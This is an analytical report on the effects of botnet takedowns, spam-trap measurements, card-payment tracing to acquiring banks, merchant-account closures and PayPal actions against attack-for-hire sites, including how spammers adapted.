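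Microsoft also had to stop the operators from regaining control of the infected machines, as Srizbi's operators had done after the McColo shutdown. Rustock seemed able to generate new domain names and check them for commands. The court gave Microsoft more than 1,500 domain names, and the company bought others that Rustock might try later. Buying them all would have been very expensive, as FireEye had found with Srizbi's, so Microsoft then asked the domain registries for help.

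Mark Rasch, a former federal prosecutor, criticized the method, warning that a hard drive can hold a great deal of information unrelated to the case. He wanted Congress to provide a separate procedure with privacy protections. The method would also be hard to use against servers in a country where a court would not cooperate.

### What the seizure did to spam

Spam volume averaged 52 billion messages a day in the week before the seizure and about 33 billion in the days after it, according to Symantec (2011). Rustock had been sending up to 13.8 billion a day, so the fall was larger than the botnet's estimated output. Rustock sent spam in bursts, so part of the difference may come from comparing averages over different days.

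eWeek's *Spam Volumes Dip Slightly as Bagle Botnet Fills Rustock Shoes* (2011) reported that volume for the whole of March fell by only about 2%, because other botnets had filled the gap. Symantec's own release gives that 2% as a fall in spam's share of email. If volume had stayed at 33 billion until the end of the month, the March average would have been about 18% below the level before the seizure.

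The evidence that the Bagle botnet replaced Rustock is also weak. Symantec wrote that other botnets had increased their activity and that Bagle was now the most active. But Bagle had averaged 8.3 billion messages a day since the end of 2010, so it was already sending at that rate while Rustock still worked. It could have moved into first place just because Rustock had disappeared. CircleID's *Who Has Taken Over As the Most Prolific Botnet Since Rustock* (2011) noted that Bagle had not replaced Rustock's volume, and its own measurements did not match Symantec's ranking.

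The computers in the botnet were still infected after 16 March. Microsoft counted more than 1.6 million of them at the end of the month and just over 700,000 in June, according to eWeek's *Rustock Botnet Size Nearly Halved Since Server Takedown* (2011). Updated security software removed the program from some, and some owners reinstalled Windows. The number fell by about 70% in both India and Russia. Boscovich said in Dark Reading's *Botnet Postmortem* that clean-up went much faster than it had for Waledac. The longer the botnet stayed offline, the fewer machines its operators could recover and the more they would have to replace.

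A year after the seizure, spam volume was still below its earlier level. The security company Commtouch estimated that spam fell from 150 billion messages a day just before the seizure to 94 billion in the first quarter of 2012, according to CircleID's *Spam Levels Still Lower a Year After Rustock*. Commtouch put Rustock's output at 30 billion a day, so the botnet's loss could explain little more than half of the fall of 56 billion. The German provider eleven measured a drop of over 60% within 24 hours of the seizure, and its *Rustock Botnet* (2012) reports that spam in February 2012 was 61.2% below its level a year earlier.

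Commtouch's starting figure is almost three times Symantec's for the same month, so only the change within each company's series is informative.

### Which event did most

Symantec estimated spam volume at about 100 billion messages a day when SpamIt closed, 52 billion just before the Rustock seizure and 33 billion just after, so the fall can be roughly divided into stages. The 2010 peak is uncertain and could be anywhere from 130 to 230 billion.

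| Period | Fall, in billions a day | Share of the fall if the peak was 130 billion | Share if it was 230 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak to SpamIt's closure | 30 or 130 | 31% | 66% |
| SpamIt's closure to the Rustock seizure | 48 | 49% | 24% |
| The week of the seizure | 19 | 20% | 10% |

These numbers come from different Symantec publications, which may not have used the same data before the company merged its spam reports in June 2011. Whether or not they did, the seizure accounts for the smallest part. Rustock had already shrunk before the seizure, from up to 44.1 billion messages a day in late 2010 to 13.8 billion in March 2011, by Symantec's estimates.

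In October 2010, Krebs wrote that SpamIt's closure had caused a "large but temporary" decline in spam. In Krebs on Security (2013), looking at a longer run of Symantec data, he called it the beginning of a steep, steady and continuing decline. He warned that his graph showed a correlation with takedowns and closures, and that other events might have contributed.

Terry Zink, who wrote both CircleID posts, dates the decline from May 2010, four months before SpamIt closed. Symantec puts the peak in July, and Kaspersky puts the first drop in late August. All three dates are too early for SpamIt's closure or Rustock's seizure to have started the decline, although SpamIt's trouble with MasterCard could have begun to hurt its affiliates by then.

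Arrests are another possible reason that some takedowns last. In December 2010 the FBI arrested a Russian accused of running the Mega-D botnet. Alex Lanstein of FireEye, which had worked on the Rustock case, told Krebs on Security (2011) that takedowns bring only temporary relief without arrests. But Rustock stayed inactive even though Microsoft had still not identified its operators in July 2011.

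SpamIt's closure and the accompanying police case are the best explanation for the middle part of the decline in spam, because they came just before it and explain why botnets that had not been taken down also stopped. The Rustock seizure seems to have made part of that drop permanent. Neither event explains why the decline began.

### What spammers did instead

Some spammers switched to malware and phishing. Kaspersky saw more emails carrying malicious programs as soon as SpamIt's affiliates lost their pharmacy income. Between February 2011 and February 2012, the email security company eleven saw malware emails rise by 50.5% and phishing emails, which try to steal passwords or card details, by 145%, while total spam fell by 61.2%.

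Those increases started from a small base. Symantec classed one in every 252 emails as phishing in March 2011, so even a rise of 145% would have left phishing at about 1% of mail. Phishing could not have replaced the volume of the missing pharmacy spam, but it may have replaced some of the income, since a stolen bank password can be worth far more than a commission on pills.

Zink described three other changes. Some spammers ran smaller campaigns to avoid attention. Some sent "snowshoe" spam, which looks like a legitimate newsletter and is sent in small amounts by many senders. Others opened fake accounts on Facebook and Twitter. He thought the takedowns had pushed spammers towards smaller campaigns, and that people's move to social networks and mobile phones had drawn spammers away from email. Both shifts would lower the counts of email spam and so look like success.

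### Ten years of data from one spam trap

A weakness of before-and-after comparisons like these is that spam volume swings widely even when nobody intervenes. In *Analyzing and Modeling Longitudinal Security Data* (2015), Edwards, Hofmeyr and colleagues tried to separate the effect of takedowns from those swings. They used a spam trap that had received 127 billion messages over ten years from 440 million internet addresses, and matched the senders to 260 internet providers in 60 countries.

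For each provider and week they divided the average daily number of addresses sending spam by the provider's number of customers. They called this rate "wickedness". They then fitted a model that predicts the logarithm of a provider's rate from its rate the week before, together with national income per head, spam levels nearby and the provider's position in the internet's network. For each takedown the model adds a separate term, β, for the week it happened and for each of the following six weeks. These terms capture whatever the other factors fail to predict:

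change by week l = e^(β₀ + β₁ + … + β_l) − 1

For Rustock, β₀ is about −0.226, and e^−0.226 is 0.798, so the rate fell by 20.2% in the first week. Terms that were not statistically significant count as zero. Where the six-week periods of two takedowns overlapped, the later entry covers both.

| Target | Date | First week | After six weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| McColo | November 2008 | −17.4% | +44.6% |
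| Mariposa | December 2009 | +35.8% | +34.8% |
| Waledac | March 2010 | not significant | −3.5% |
| SpamIt's closure | October 2010 | not significant | +6.1% |
| Bredolab, with SpamIt | October 2010 | −11.8% | −17.2% |
| Rustock | March 2011 | −20.2% | −13.9% |
| Coreflood, with Rustock | April 2011 | −7.3% | +13.8% |
| Kelihos | September 2011 | +6.4% | +31.6% |
| Kelihos variant | April 2012 | not significant | +30.1% |
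| Hermes-Carberp | June 2012 | +21.4% | +9.0% |
| Grum, with Hermes-Carberp | July 2012 | −11.3% | +49.4% |
| Virut | January 2013 | −21.7% | +113.8% |

Six of the twelve takedowns reduced the rate in the first week, and only three left it lower after six weeks. Bredolab and Rustock, the two takedowns in which the authorities physically seized servers, were the two with a substantial lasting effect, but two cases are too few to establish that seizure caused it. Edwards and colleagues concluded that other interventions were probably the main cause of the long decline.

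Their results for individual takedowns seem inconsistent with other measurements. Six weeks after McColo went down, their rate was 44.6% higher, but IronPort, Google and the University of Washington all still measured far less spam than before at about that time or later. Every company that measured spam around SpamIt's closure saw a drop, but the researchers' model shows no significant one. Part of the discrepancy may arise because they counted machines, and a machine that sends half as much spam still counts as one. But they got essentially identical results when they analyzed messages per customer. They acknowledge that one trap may have caught mail from only a few unsophisticated gangs.

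The model also lacks a comparison group. A takedown affects every provider at once, so its estimated effect includes anything else that changed spam worldwide in the same weeks. And a six-week window cannot capture a slow effect. If SpamIt's affiliates spent the autumn trying one poor substitute after another, their withdrawal would appear as a gradual decline in spam.

The same model does show a lasting change in spam's behaviour around the time SpamIt closed. Edwards and colleagues used the model to estimate when its terms shifted, and got December 2010 and June 2012. They suggest that better adaptive filters caused the first shift, but also note that Google had deployed such filters as early as 2006. SpamIt's closure two months before the shift fits the date better. Edwards and colleagues connect the 2012 shift to stricter rules for merchants who take card payments.

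### Regions where takedowns backfired

A takedown that reduced spam worldwide could increase it in particular countries. Six weeks after the Bredolab action, the spam rate in the Czech Republic had nearly doubled. After the Grum takedown, the rate fell in South America and rose in the rest of the world. Edwards and colleagues suggest that operators who lose machines in one place look for vulnerable ones elsewhere. In Kaspersky's 2010 figures, spam from Europe and Brazil grew after Cutwail lost its American machines, which is consistent with that explanation.

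Some of these results could also be due to chance. One Pakistani provider's rate rose more than 800-fold in a single week in April 2011. With a dozen takedowns and so many countries, a few large increases would follow takedowns by coincidence. The researchers found no characteristic that consistently identified the places at risk.

### Takedowns after 2011

In the table, spam rates were 30 to 114% higher six weeks after the takedowns of Kelihos, Grum and Virut, which makes those takedowns look like failures. Spam in the researchers' trap was falling overall by then, however, so these percentages start from a lower level than those for McColo or Rustock. From mid-2012 the researchers' data also diverged from Spamhaus's, which showed a brief rise in spam while theirs showed a continued fall.

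Botnet operators had meanwhile learned from the loss of central servers. TDL-4, malware that had infected 4.5 million computers by mid-2011, passed orders between infected machines through a peer-to-peer network, much as Storm had, and had several fallback mechanisms.

Microsoft continued to use the courts, and in March 2020 it announced that an American court had let it take over servers of Necurs, another large spam botnet. Microsoft's analysts had predicted more than six million domain names that the botnet would generate over the following 25 months, so that registries could block them.

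Police went further against Emotet, a botnet that spread malicious software by email. In January 2021 forces from several countries took control of its servers, and in April an update they had distributed removed the program from infected computers. Emotet returned in November 2021, when computers infected with another program, TrickBot, began installing it. The interruption had lasted about ten months, far longer than the two weeks that spam took to start rising after McColo's shutdown. But Emotet's operators could rebuild using computers that another gang had already infected.

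## Tracing spam purchases to three banks

Botnet operators who lost machines to a takedown could infect more or rent someone else's. The shops they advertised needed banks willing to take their customers' card payments, and those were harder to get. Levchenko and colleagues traced three months of spam to these banks and reported in May 2011 that three banks handled payment for over 95% of the spam-advertised goods they had studied.

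The finding made payment look like the best place to attack spam, although the researchers could only estimate how long a shop would take to find another bank.

### From a billion links to a bank

The researchers collected links from spam sent between 1 August and 31 October 2010. Seven collections came from outside partners, including anti-spam companies. The team gathered the rest by running captured spam programs in isolation and reading the messages they were told to send. The combined collections held nearly 969 million links to 17.8 million domains. Most of the domains led to no website, because Rustock's operators had put millions of random domain names in their messages to fill the blocklists with useless entries.

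A crawler, a program that loads web pages automatically, then opened links in ordinary Firefox browsers within half an hour of their arrival. It did not need to open them all, since links to the same domain nearly always led to the same seller. The domains it visited accounted for 98% of the links. Stefan Savage, one of the study's leaders, explained in ;login:'s *Interview with Stefan Savage* (2011) that some hosting companies blocked visitors who came too often, so the team spread its visits over many internet addresses.

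Software grouped pages whose underlying text was at least 75% alike. The researchers used brand names such as Viagra and Rolex to find the groups that sold medicines, fake luxury goods ("replicas") or software. They then wrote search patterns to recognise each affiliate program's shops, helped by copies of the shop software from two large programs, GlavMed and RX-Promotion. Savage checked tens of thousands of pages by eye. This produced a list of 45 affiliate programs and store brands that used 69,002 domains.

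The researchers bought spam-advertised products to find out which banks handled the payments. A card payment carries a reference number that identifies the merchant's bank, but ordinary prepaid cards didn't show it on their statements, and the merchant's name on a statement was often false. Eventually a card company agreed to supply a new Visa card for each order, along with the full transaction records. The researchers attempted 120 orders. The card system authorised 76 of them, and authorisation was enough to identify the bank. Payment went through for 56 orders, and 49 of those arrived.

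### What the researchers found at each link

One Russian registrar (a company that sells domain names), NauNet, had sold almost 40% of the spam-advertised domains, while more than 80 other registrars each served a single program. Hosting was less concentrated by company, and the largest provider, Evolva Telecom in Romania, had a little over 10% of the web servers. It was much more concentrated by machine, with over 80% of the spam leading to shops at just 100 internet addresses.

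The goods came from 13 suppliers. Nearly all the pills came from India and all the replicas from China, while most of the herbal products came from the United States. Levchenko and colleagues saw no bottleneck among these suppliers, but they had ordered only a few products. There may be a bottleneck further up the supply chain. *Concentrating Correctly on Cybercrime Concentration* (Clayton, Moore and Christin, 2015) cites a study in which about half of the unlicensed online pharmacies appeared to get their stock from at most nine production facilities.

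The 76 authorised orders went through 13 banks by the researchers' count, although they list 14 in a table. Orders placed with the same program nearly always went to the same bank, whichever of its shops took the order. The team therefore assigned each program's spam to the bank it had observed. Adding up the spam shares that it lists for each program gives roughly this division:

| Acquiring bank | Main programs | Share of the spam studied |
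|---|---|---|
| Azerigazbank, Azerbaijan | RX-Promotion, Pharmacy Express, GlavMed | 63% |
| St. Kitts & Nevis Anguilla National Bank | ZedCash (herbal products and replicas) | 18% |
| DnB Nord, Latvia | EvaPharmacy, Online Pharmacy | 15% |
| All others | Software sellers and small programs | 4% |

### How far the 95% reaches

The 95% is a share of spam, weighted by how often each program's links appeared in the collections. Some press accounts described it as a share of the researchers' own purchases. Benton's *Study Sees Way to Win Spam Fight*, which summarises a New York Times report, states that three companies handled 95% of the card transactions for the drugs and herbal remedies the team bought. That can't be right, because eight other banks also took orders for such products. Even if all 76 orders had been for drugs and herbal remedies, the three companies could have handled at most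 about 90% of them.

Medicines, replicas and software accounted for 38% of the links in the collections. The rest included Rustock's junk, and pornography and gambling, which the team left out for institutional reasons. The study doesn't cover phishing or malware. A thief who steals a bank password doesn't need a merchant account, and some spammers turned to phishing and malware after SpamIt closed. Virus Bulletin's *95% of spam monetized through three banks* (2011) made the same objection to reports that closing the three banks would end spam.

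Assigning a whole program to one bank is a reasonable shortcut, and the researchers found only two exceptions. But they paid only with Visa cards, so they would have missed a different bank used for MasterCard payments. They also bought no prescription drugs, so they would have missed a separate bank used only for a program's riskiest sales.

SpamIt closed on 1 October, in the middle of the collection period. Affiliates were changing programs while the team was measuring, so the shares in the table are averages over the whole period.

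### Why a large share is not enough

Clayton and colleagues reviewed about ten years of cybercrime research and found that researchers often recommend action wherever they see crime concentrated, without asking why. Criminals may gather at one registrar because it is cheap, because stricter registrars have thrown them out, or because they copied a successful rival. In such cases, closing the registrar raises their costs slightly and scatters them among other registrars, where defenders find them harder to track.

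Incomplete data can make criminal activity look more concentrated than it is. One public list of phishing sites contained about 40% of all phishing addresses but every address that imitated PayPal, so researchers who relied on it overestimated the share of phishing that targeted PayPal.

Clayton and colleagues therefore propose asking four questions about a concentration: whether it is real, why disrupting it would hurt the criminals, how they would respond, and whether the people able to act have any reason to do so. NauNet's 40% is probably a poor target because of how the criminals would respond. *On the Effects of Registrar-level Intervention* (Liu, Levchenko and colleagues, 2011) studied two attempts to keep spammers from getting domains. China's registry raised the price of a .cn domain about tenfold, limited the number each person could hold and began checking buyers' identities. Abusive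 registrations there almost stopped, but spammers moved to Russia's .ru. When eNom, one of the largest registrars, started disabling fake pharmacies' domains, the owners moved others away before eNom reached them.

The bank figure has a similar weakness, because five programs (RX-Promotion, Mailien, which ran Pharmacy Express, ZedCash, GlavMed and EvaPharmacy) accounted for about 87% of the spam in the study. If each program uses one bank, at most five banks will handle that 87%, even if thousands of others would take the business. So the short list of banks partly reflects the short list of programs, and does not show that willing banks were scarce.

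### Replacing a domain, a host or a bank

Besides the short list, Levchenko and colleagues based their argument on a comparison of what a spammer would pay, and how long he would wait, to replace each resource. The figures below are theirs, from 2010 and early 2011, except for the time needed to get a domain, which Savage gave in Scientific American's *Secret to Stopping Spam*.

| Resource | Alternatives | Cost and time to replace |
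|---|---|---|
| Domain | About 900 accredited registrars | Often under $1 each in bulk; hours |
| Hosting | Thousands of companies and millions of infected computers | From $30 a month, or $5 to $200 per 1,000 infected computers; on demand |
| Merchant account | Few banks that knowingly accept such business | Setup fees and money held back; days or weeks |

A shop that applies directly to a bank must satisfy the bank, the card network and a payment processor, the company that passes transactions between them. Using an account that a processor provides can be faster, but the team found no processor that could set one up in under five days. These processors also hold back a large part of the shop's money in case of trouble.

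Lost sales probably cost more than the fees. SpamIt's leaked records show $92 million in card charges over nearly three years, or just under $90,000 a day. If a program of that size lost its only account for five days, it would miss more than $400,000 in sales. If it lost a thousand domains instead, it could replace them for less than $1,000 and be selling again that day.

That calculation assumes the program has no account at another bank. A program with two banks could switch its shops to the other one and lose very little. Levchenko and colleagues saw something similar when they kept ordering from the main programs for four months after the study. One DrugRevenue order failed for lack of funds, and the program immediately retried it through two other banks.

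Most programs in those later orders either kept their bank or moved to another that the team had already seen, which the researchers took as a sign that few banks were available. The only new bank was Bank Standard, also in Azerbaijan. RX-Promotion, GlavMed and Mailien, which together had sent about 59% of the spam in the study, all moved there from Azerigazbank around 25 January 2011. The team doesn't say why they moved or whether they lost sales, but the shared date suggests that they used the same processor. If so, a processor with good contacts could find a new bank for most of the trade at once, and might do it in less than the five-day minimum for an outsider.

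Simonite (2016), in *Spam Trail Leads to China's Three Largest Banks*, reported that Damon McCoy, who had helped run the earlier purchases, had since made 300 more, all of fake luxury goods. Three banks again handled nearly all of them (97%), but this time they were the three largest in China.

### Refusing payment at the customer's bank

Defenders could press the acquiring banks to drop their spam customers, but Levchenko and colleagues expected this to take longer than a spammer would need to open a new account. Selling the goods might not be illegal in the bank's country.

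They preferred to act through the issuing banks, which give customers their cards. Most of spam's income came from Western customers, above all Americans. American issuing banks could refuse online payments to any acquiring bank on a list of those serving spam shops, but only for certain types of merchant. Investigators would keep buying from the shops, so that when a program changed banks, they could identify the new one and add it to the list before the program had recovered the cost of moving.

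Savage wrote in a comment on CircleID's *University of California Identifies the Next Hard Target in a Never Ending War* that an investigator who places an order can identify the bank a minute later, while a spam shop needs days to open an account. He considered this difference in speed more important than the small number of banks.

A successful order takes about a minute, but 44 of the team's 120 attempts failed. Almost half of the failures were with ZedCash, which the team suspects had become wary of so many orders. To get orders accepted, the team had to match the buyer's internet address to the delivery address, avoid free email accounts and answer confirmation calls. If affiliate programs learned to spot investigators, the list would go out of date.

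Card networks already classify merchants by type, using a numerical code that the acquiring bank assigns. About 85% of the team's pharmacy orders carried the code for drug stores, and all the software orders carried the code for software shops. Levchenko and colleagues thought Visa's heavy fines for false codes might explain this accuracy. ZedCash's orders carried a vague direct-marketing code that many lawful businesses also use, so blocking it would catch more innocent merchants. If accurate codes led to refused payments, other programs would have a reason to copy ZedCash.

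American issuing banks had already set a precedent by refusing some online gambling payments. The researchers saw a legal basis for also refusing payments for prescription drugs, replicas and pirated software, but were less sure about herbal products, which the law barely regulates. Savage told Scientific American that he expected resistance from banks, which would not want more rules on payments, and from civil-liberties groups uneasy about using the card networks to enforce public policy.

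Suresh Ramasubramanian, an anti-spam specialist who wrote the CircleID article, doubted that cutting off card payments would stop spammers for long. He said they could find banks in countries with weaker regulators, or take payment in virtual currencies such as bitcoin or through hawala, an informal network for transferring money. Savage replied that criminals might pay one another that way, but a shop has to collect from ordinary people, few of whom would use hawala to buy a fake Rolex. Savage's argument seems the better one for 2011, when hardly any shoppers held bitcoin.

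Ramasubramanian's other objection is harder to answer. Card companies usually act against a merchant when customers dispute its charges, but pill buyers rarely did, because they wanted the pills and usually got them. The banks therefore had little reason of their own to refuse the payments, and the companies whose drugs and watches the shops were copying had much more reason to act.

No one tested the issuing-bank proposal during the study. The team calculated how much spam would lose its bank if particular banks stopped serving it, but didn't try to get any account closed. Publicity alone had some effect. According to Virus Bulletin, DnB Nord's Norwegian parent company had confirmed by 25 May 2011 that the bank no longer worked with the customer in question. But EvaPharmacy, the largest program the researchers had traced to DnB Nord, had already moved to a bank in Russia.

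## What happened when merchant accounts were shut down

In November 2011, companies whose products the spam shops copied began getting the shops' merchant accounts closed. The research group that had traced most spam purchases to three banks was still placing orders, so it could see what each shop did after losing an account. *Priceless* (McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues, 2012) reports that almost every account that drew a complaint stopped taking payments within 30 days. Most pill sellers then found another bank, at some cost. Many sellers of pirated software seem to have stopped, at least for a while. It is harder to tell whether this reduced spam, because the researchers did not measure it.

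### How a card payment reaches a shop

When a customer types a card number into a payment page, the shop sends the number and the price to its own bank, called the acquiring bank. The acquiring bank passes a request over the card network to the bank that issued the card. The issuing bank can see which bank is asking, that bank's country, the amount and a code for the type of merchant. If it approves the payment, it reserves the money. The money moves when the shop asks for settlement, perhaps a day later. If the shop never asks, the reservation lapses.

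Cardholders can contest a charge many months later, and if the shop has disappeared by then, its acquiring bank bears the loss. Many banks therefore refuse online pharmacies, and the rest charge for the risk. An ordinary retailer might pay less than 2% of its sales in fees, while a high-risk shop might pay 10% or more, plus up to $2 a transaction. Processors that take high-risk shops also commonly hold back 10% of a shop's revenue for 90 to 180 days, and a shop accused of a crime can lose all of that money.

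A bank holding back 10% of card sales from SpamIt, a large program, would have had roughly $800,000 to $1.6 million of the program's money at any given time. McCoy and colleagues write that a seller forced to change banks can often forfeit more than $1 million.

### Visa's new rules and the test purchase

In June 2011 Visa tightened its rules, classing pharmacies as high-risk merchants alongside gambling sites and some kinds of direct marketing. It named the unlawful sale of prescription drugs and the sale of counterfeits as examples of illegal transactions. To sign up new high-risk online merchants, a bank needed $100 million in equity capital and a good record in Visa's risk programs. Visa also raised its fines, and a bank that kept breaking the rules could lose the right to offer merchant accounts. From December 2011 Visa required the companies that sell accounts and processing to high-risk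 merchants to register.

Someone still had to report the shops, and the brand owners had the strongest motive. In 2010 brand owners, payment companies and a White House office for intellectual property agreed on a quicker way to handle complaints. In September 2011 the International Anti-Counterfeiting Coalition, a trade body, announced a portal where its members could report shops.

Suppose a software company finds a shop selling pirated copies of its program. An investigator buys a copy with a Visa card, and the transaction record identifies the shop's acquiring bank and merchant account. The company sends this evidence to Visa, which tells the bank to deal with the shop or face fines. Few shops earn a bank enough in fees to justify that risk, so the bank closes the account. The purchase costs the software company a few tens of dollars, and the process takes weeks.

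Visa now also expects the brand owner to try to stop the seller directly before complaining. A test purchase is optional but can speed up the case considerably.

### Two years of orders

The researchers followed 40 affiliate programs, 25 selling pills and 15 selling pirated software. They tried to buy 676 times over two years, counting the relevant orders from their earlier study. The card system authorised 429 of these orders, through 30 banks. Brand owners and financial companies told them the dates of about 170 complaints against the accounts of more than 25 programs.

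The programs kept changing banks, even before the complaints. DnB Nord in Latvia closed nearly all its accounts of this kind in mid-February 2011, three months before the three-bank finding appeared, so press coverage of the finding cannot have caused the closures. Much of the pharmacy business later moved to Mauritius and Georgia, and some of it then to two large Chinese banks. Most of the software programs used the same four banks until late November 2011, when three of those banks disappeared from the data and new ones gradually replaced them. Complaints were only part of the cause, since one of the four, Latvijas Krajbanka, was caught up in an unrelated banking crisis that month.

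PharmCash, a small pharmacy program, had one merchant account at the State Bank of Mauritius and one at TBC Bank in Georgia. A brand owner complained about both in mid-November 2011, and both were closed within two months, which was unusually slow. PharmCash opened a new account at each bank. After more complaints it lost those too and opened accounts at the Bank of China and the Agricultural Bank of China.

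To see whether this was typical, the researchers took every account that had stopped appearing in their orders and checked what happened when they next tried to buy from the same program. They knew of complaints against 48 of these 233 accounts.

| What happened next | Pills, no complaint (141) | Pills, complaint (32) | Software, no complaint (44) | Software, complaint (16) | All, no complaint (185) | All, complaint (48) |
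|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same bank, account seen before | 17 (12%) | 2 (6%) | 3 (7%) | 1 (6%) | 20 (11%) | 3 (6%) |
| Same bank, new account | 32 (23%) | 1 (3%) | 15 (34%) | 1 (6%) | 47 (25%) | 2 (4%) |
| Different bank, account seen before | 15 (11%) | 9 (28%) | 5 (11%) | 4 (25%) | 20 (11%) | 13 (27%) |
| Different bank, new account | 51 (36%) | 16 (50%) | 13 (30%) | 4 (25%) | 64 (35%) | 20 (42%) |
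| No further successful purchase | 26 (18%) | 4 (13%) | 8 (18%) | 6 (38%) | 34 (18%) | 10 (21%) |

Across all accounts, complaints barely changed how often a program stopped selling to the researchers. No further purchase succeeded after 10 of the 48 accounts with complaints (21%), compared with 18% of the others. At the 18% rate, the number would have been about nine.

Purchases ended at 38% of the software accounts with complaints and 18% of those without. For pills the pattern reversed, with 13% for accounts with complaints and 18% for those without, so the pill sellers under pressure apparently did slightly better. But the 38% is six accounts out of 16, and the 13% is four out of 32. If complaints had made no difference, a software gap at least this large would still occur by chance about one time in nine, even if the accounts were independent, which they weren't, because one program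 could own several.

The evidence that sellers had to move is much firmer. Programs stayed at the same bank 36% of the time after losing an account without a known complaint, but only 10% of the time after a complaint, a gap unlikely to be due to chance. Sellers that changed banks lost sales during the switch and probably lost the money held back. For more than a quarter of the accounts with complaints, though, the program moved to an account at another bank that the researchers had already seen it use, and so lost much less time.

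The samples were not random. The researchers placed orders when they had cards and addresses available, with a gap from about April to August 2011, and brand owners chose whom to complain about. All the orders used Visa. Some programs learned to recognise the researchers and refused their orders, which would look like a seller going out of business. Accounts that closed near the end of the study also left less time for a later purchase. Both problems could exaggerate the effect of complaints. But some of the 185 accounts may have drawn complaints the researchers never heard about, which would hide part of the effect.

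In addition to the counts, McCoy and colleagues drew on about a dozen programs they had joined as affiliates and on the Russian-language forums where sellers talked. In late November 2011, OEMPay, a program that sold pirated software, told its affiliates that its bank had stopped working and that it would close while it looked for another. One forum member wrote that "the sun is setting on the OEM era" (OEM was the trade's name for such software). A week later, according to the forums, every OEM program had closed.

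That was an exaggeration. Ten of the 16 software accounts that drew complaints were followed by another successful purchase, and at least two programs kept their banks throughout. But the software sellers were clearly in worse trouble than the pill sellers. The complaining company pursued all the software programs and went after each new account they opened. A broker who arranged a new account for one of them could expect it to be shut down within weeks, and so had little reason to take the client. Complaints against pharmacies covered fewer of the programs, and the pharmacy trade was larger and more profitable. Pill sellers still felt the pressure. In March 2012 an affiliate wrote that Visa was "burning us with napalm" and complained of many declined orders.

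### How sellers adapted, and what it cost them

Complaints usually began with an undercover order, so many pharmacies tried to refuse them. Fourteen programs telephoned buyers before accepting an order, usually only the first time. RxPayouts and 33Drugs asked for scans of a driving licence, the card or a card statement. Club-First asked new customers for a prescription after its operator had complained on a forum about test purchases. Other shops blocked cards from particular issuing banks. 4RX stopped offering Visa to American customers but kept it for visitors from European addresses.

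These checks drove away real customers. After RxPayouts began asking new customers for photo identification in January 2012, one affiliate reported that his sales to them had fallen to zero, and another said that only about 10% of his orders were going through. In the profit formula, this lowers p, the share of orders the shop manages to charge. If p had been 10% in the Storm botnet's pharmacy campaign, income per million messages would have been 39 cents instead of $3.93.

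Some programs accepted only customers who had bought before. Repeat orders can make up 30% of a pharmacy's sales, so this could cost a seller the other 70%. These programs also had little reason to pay for spam, since its purpose is to bring in new customers.

Two programs selling pirated software, which the researchers call OmegabidSoft and CD OEM, kept their banks by dropping the complaining company's products and continuing to sell pirated copies of everyone else's. They lost the sales of only one brand. This worked because only a brand's owner can complain about its misuse, and the other owners had not organised themselves to do so. In mid-2012 several pharmacies tried a similar move, replacing the name Viagra with the drug's generic name, sildenafil. They risked losing American customers who had never heard of sildenafil, and the change might not have protected them, since the card networks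 might also accept complaints about patents.

Pharmacies also began to disguise their sales. When the study started in 2010, banks gave close to 90% of the researchers' pharmacy orders the correct merchant code. After Visa declared the pharmacy codes high-risk, that share fell. Almost half the orders in the last eight months of the study carried a false code, such as one for cosmetics or groceries, and in the final two months about 70% did. Sellers and their processors risked heavy fines for this. The false codes also made it harder for American banks to use merchant codes to decide which payments to refuse, as Levchenko and colleagues had wanted.

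A few sellers ran their payments through the accounts of unrelated businesses. From August to October 2011, ZedCash and another pharmacy program took payments through the account of an online wallet company. A program selling software used the account of a car rental agency in Spain. Many banks shut down such arrangements as soon as they learned of them, without waiting for a brand owner to complain.

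Giving up cards was the most expensive choice, since cards had brought in over 95% of revenue at one large pharmacy program. After losing its card accounts, 4RX offered Western Union transfers and payments from bank accounts, and an American pharmacy offered cash on delivery. Software sellers tried PayPal and bitcoin, reportedly without success. These cases support Savage's argument that ordinary shoppers would not use unfamiliar payment methods to buy from spam shops.

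### What the closures did to spam

The complaints came too late to explain most of the fall in spam. Symantec's estimate of spam volume had already fallen to 39.2 billion messages a day in June 2011, the month Visa's new rules took effect and five months before the complaints started. By 2012 it had fallen only to about 30 billion. If closed accounts had caused all of that later drop, they would account for 5% to 9% of the total fall since the 2010 peak.

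The complaints also worked best against the programs that sent the least spam. In the three-bank study, software sellers and small programs together sent only about 4% of the spam. The pharmacies behind most of the spam usually found another bank.

Payment trouble may still have contributed earlier. SpamIt lost its MasterCard processing in December 2009, months before spam peaked, and at any time only a small minority of the programs in *Priceless* could take MasterCard. The study cannot show what effect losing MasterCard had, because it began in 2010 and used only Visa cards. Edwards and colleagues connected the mid-2012 shift in their spam-trap data with stricter rules for merchants, but a botnet takedown happened the same month, so the timing alone can't distinguish between the two explanations.

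Cisco recorded a new peak in spam in 2014, so the account closures did not keep volume down for long, although that spam may have been advertising other products. Google (2015) listed the disruption of payments to illegal pharmacies and counterfeit software shops among its academic partners' successes. Many of the shops' accounts were closed, particularly the software sellers', but the closures don't show how much spam was sent.

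### PayPal closures and police seizures against attack-for-hire websites

Attack-for-hire websites charge customers a few dollars a month to knock targets offline by flooding them with traffic. The customers often have little technical skill, and many of the victims are people playing online games. Like spam shops, these sites need ordinary people to pay them. Defenders have tried both payment closures and seizures against the sites, which makes them a second test case for the two methods.

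In *Stress Testing the Booters* (2016), Karami, Park and McCoy worked with PayPal to close booter sites' accounts. For about six weeks from 22 April 2014, their software recorded which PayPal account each site was using. The researchers then began reporting the accounts to PayPal, which froze them and the money in them and looked for others. They followed 23 sites until 24 July.

Accounts lasted an average of 7.84 days before the reports began and 3.07 days afterwards. The share of time that PayPal payment was unavailable rose from 20% to 63%. Seven of the 23 sites closed, and some blamed the frozen money. One site kept going by using 22 accounts in about seven weeks. The researchers had picked sites that could take PayPal at least half the time before the campaign, so some decline was likely anyway, but one this large was unlikely.

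Most of the surviving sites added bitcoin, but their customers were slow to adopt it. Fewer than 2% of people who registered with Lizard Stresser, which took only bitcoin, bought a subscription, compared with 15% and 23% at two sites that accepted PayPal. Lizard Stresser also drew a lot of press coverage, so many people may have registered out of curiosity, but in 42 of its 225 support requests, people asked to pay by PayPal. *Booting the Booters*, by Collier, Thomas and colleagues, describes research that found only 11% of the customers who had used PayPal at another site, vDOS, switched to bitcoin.

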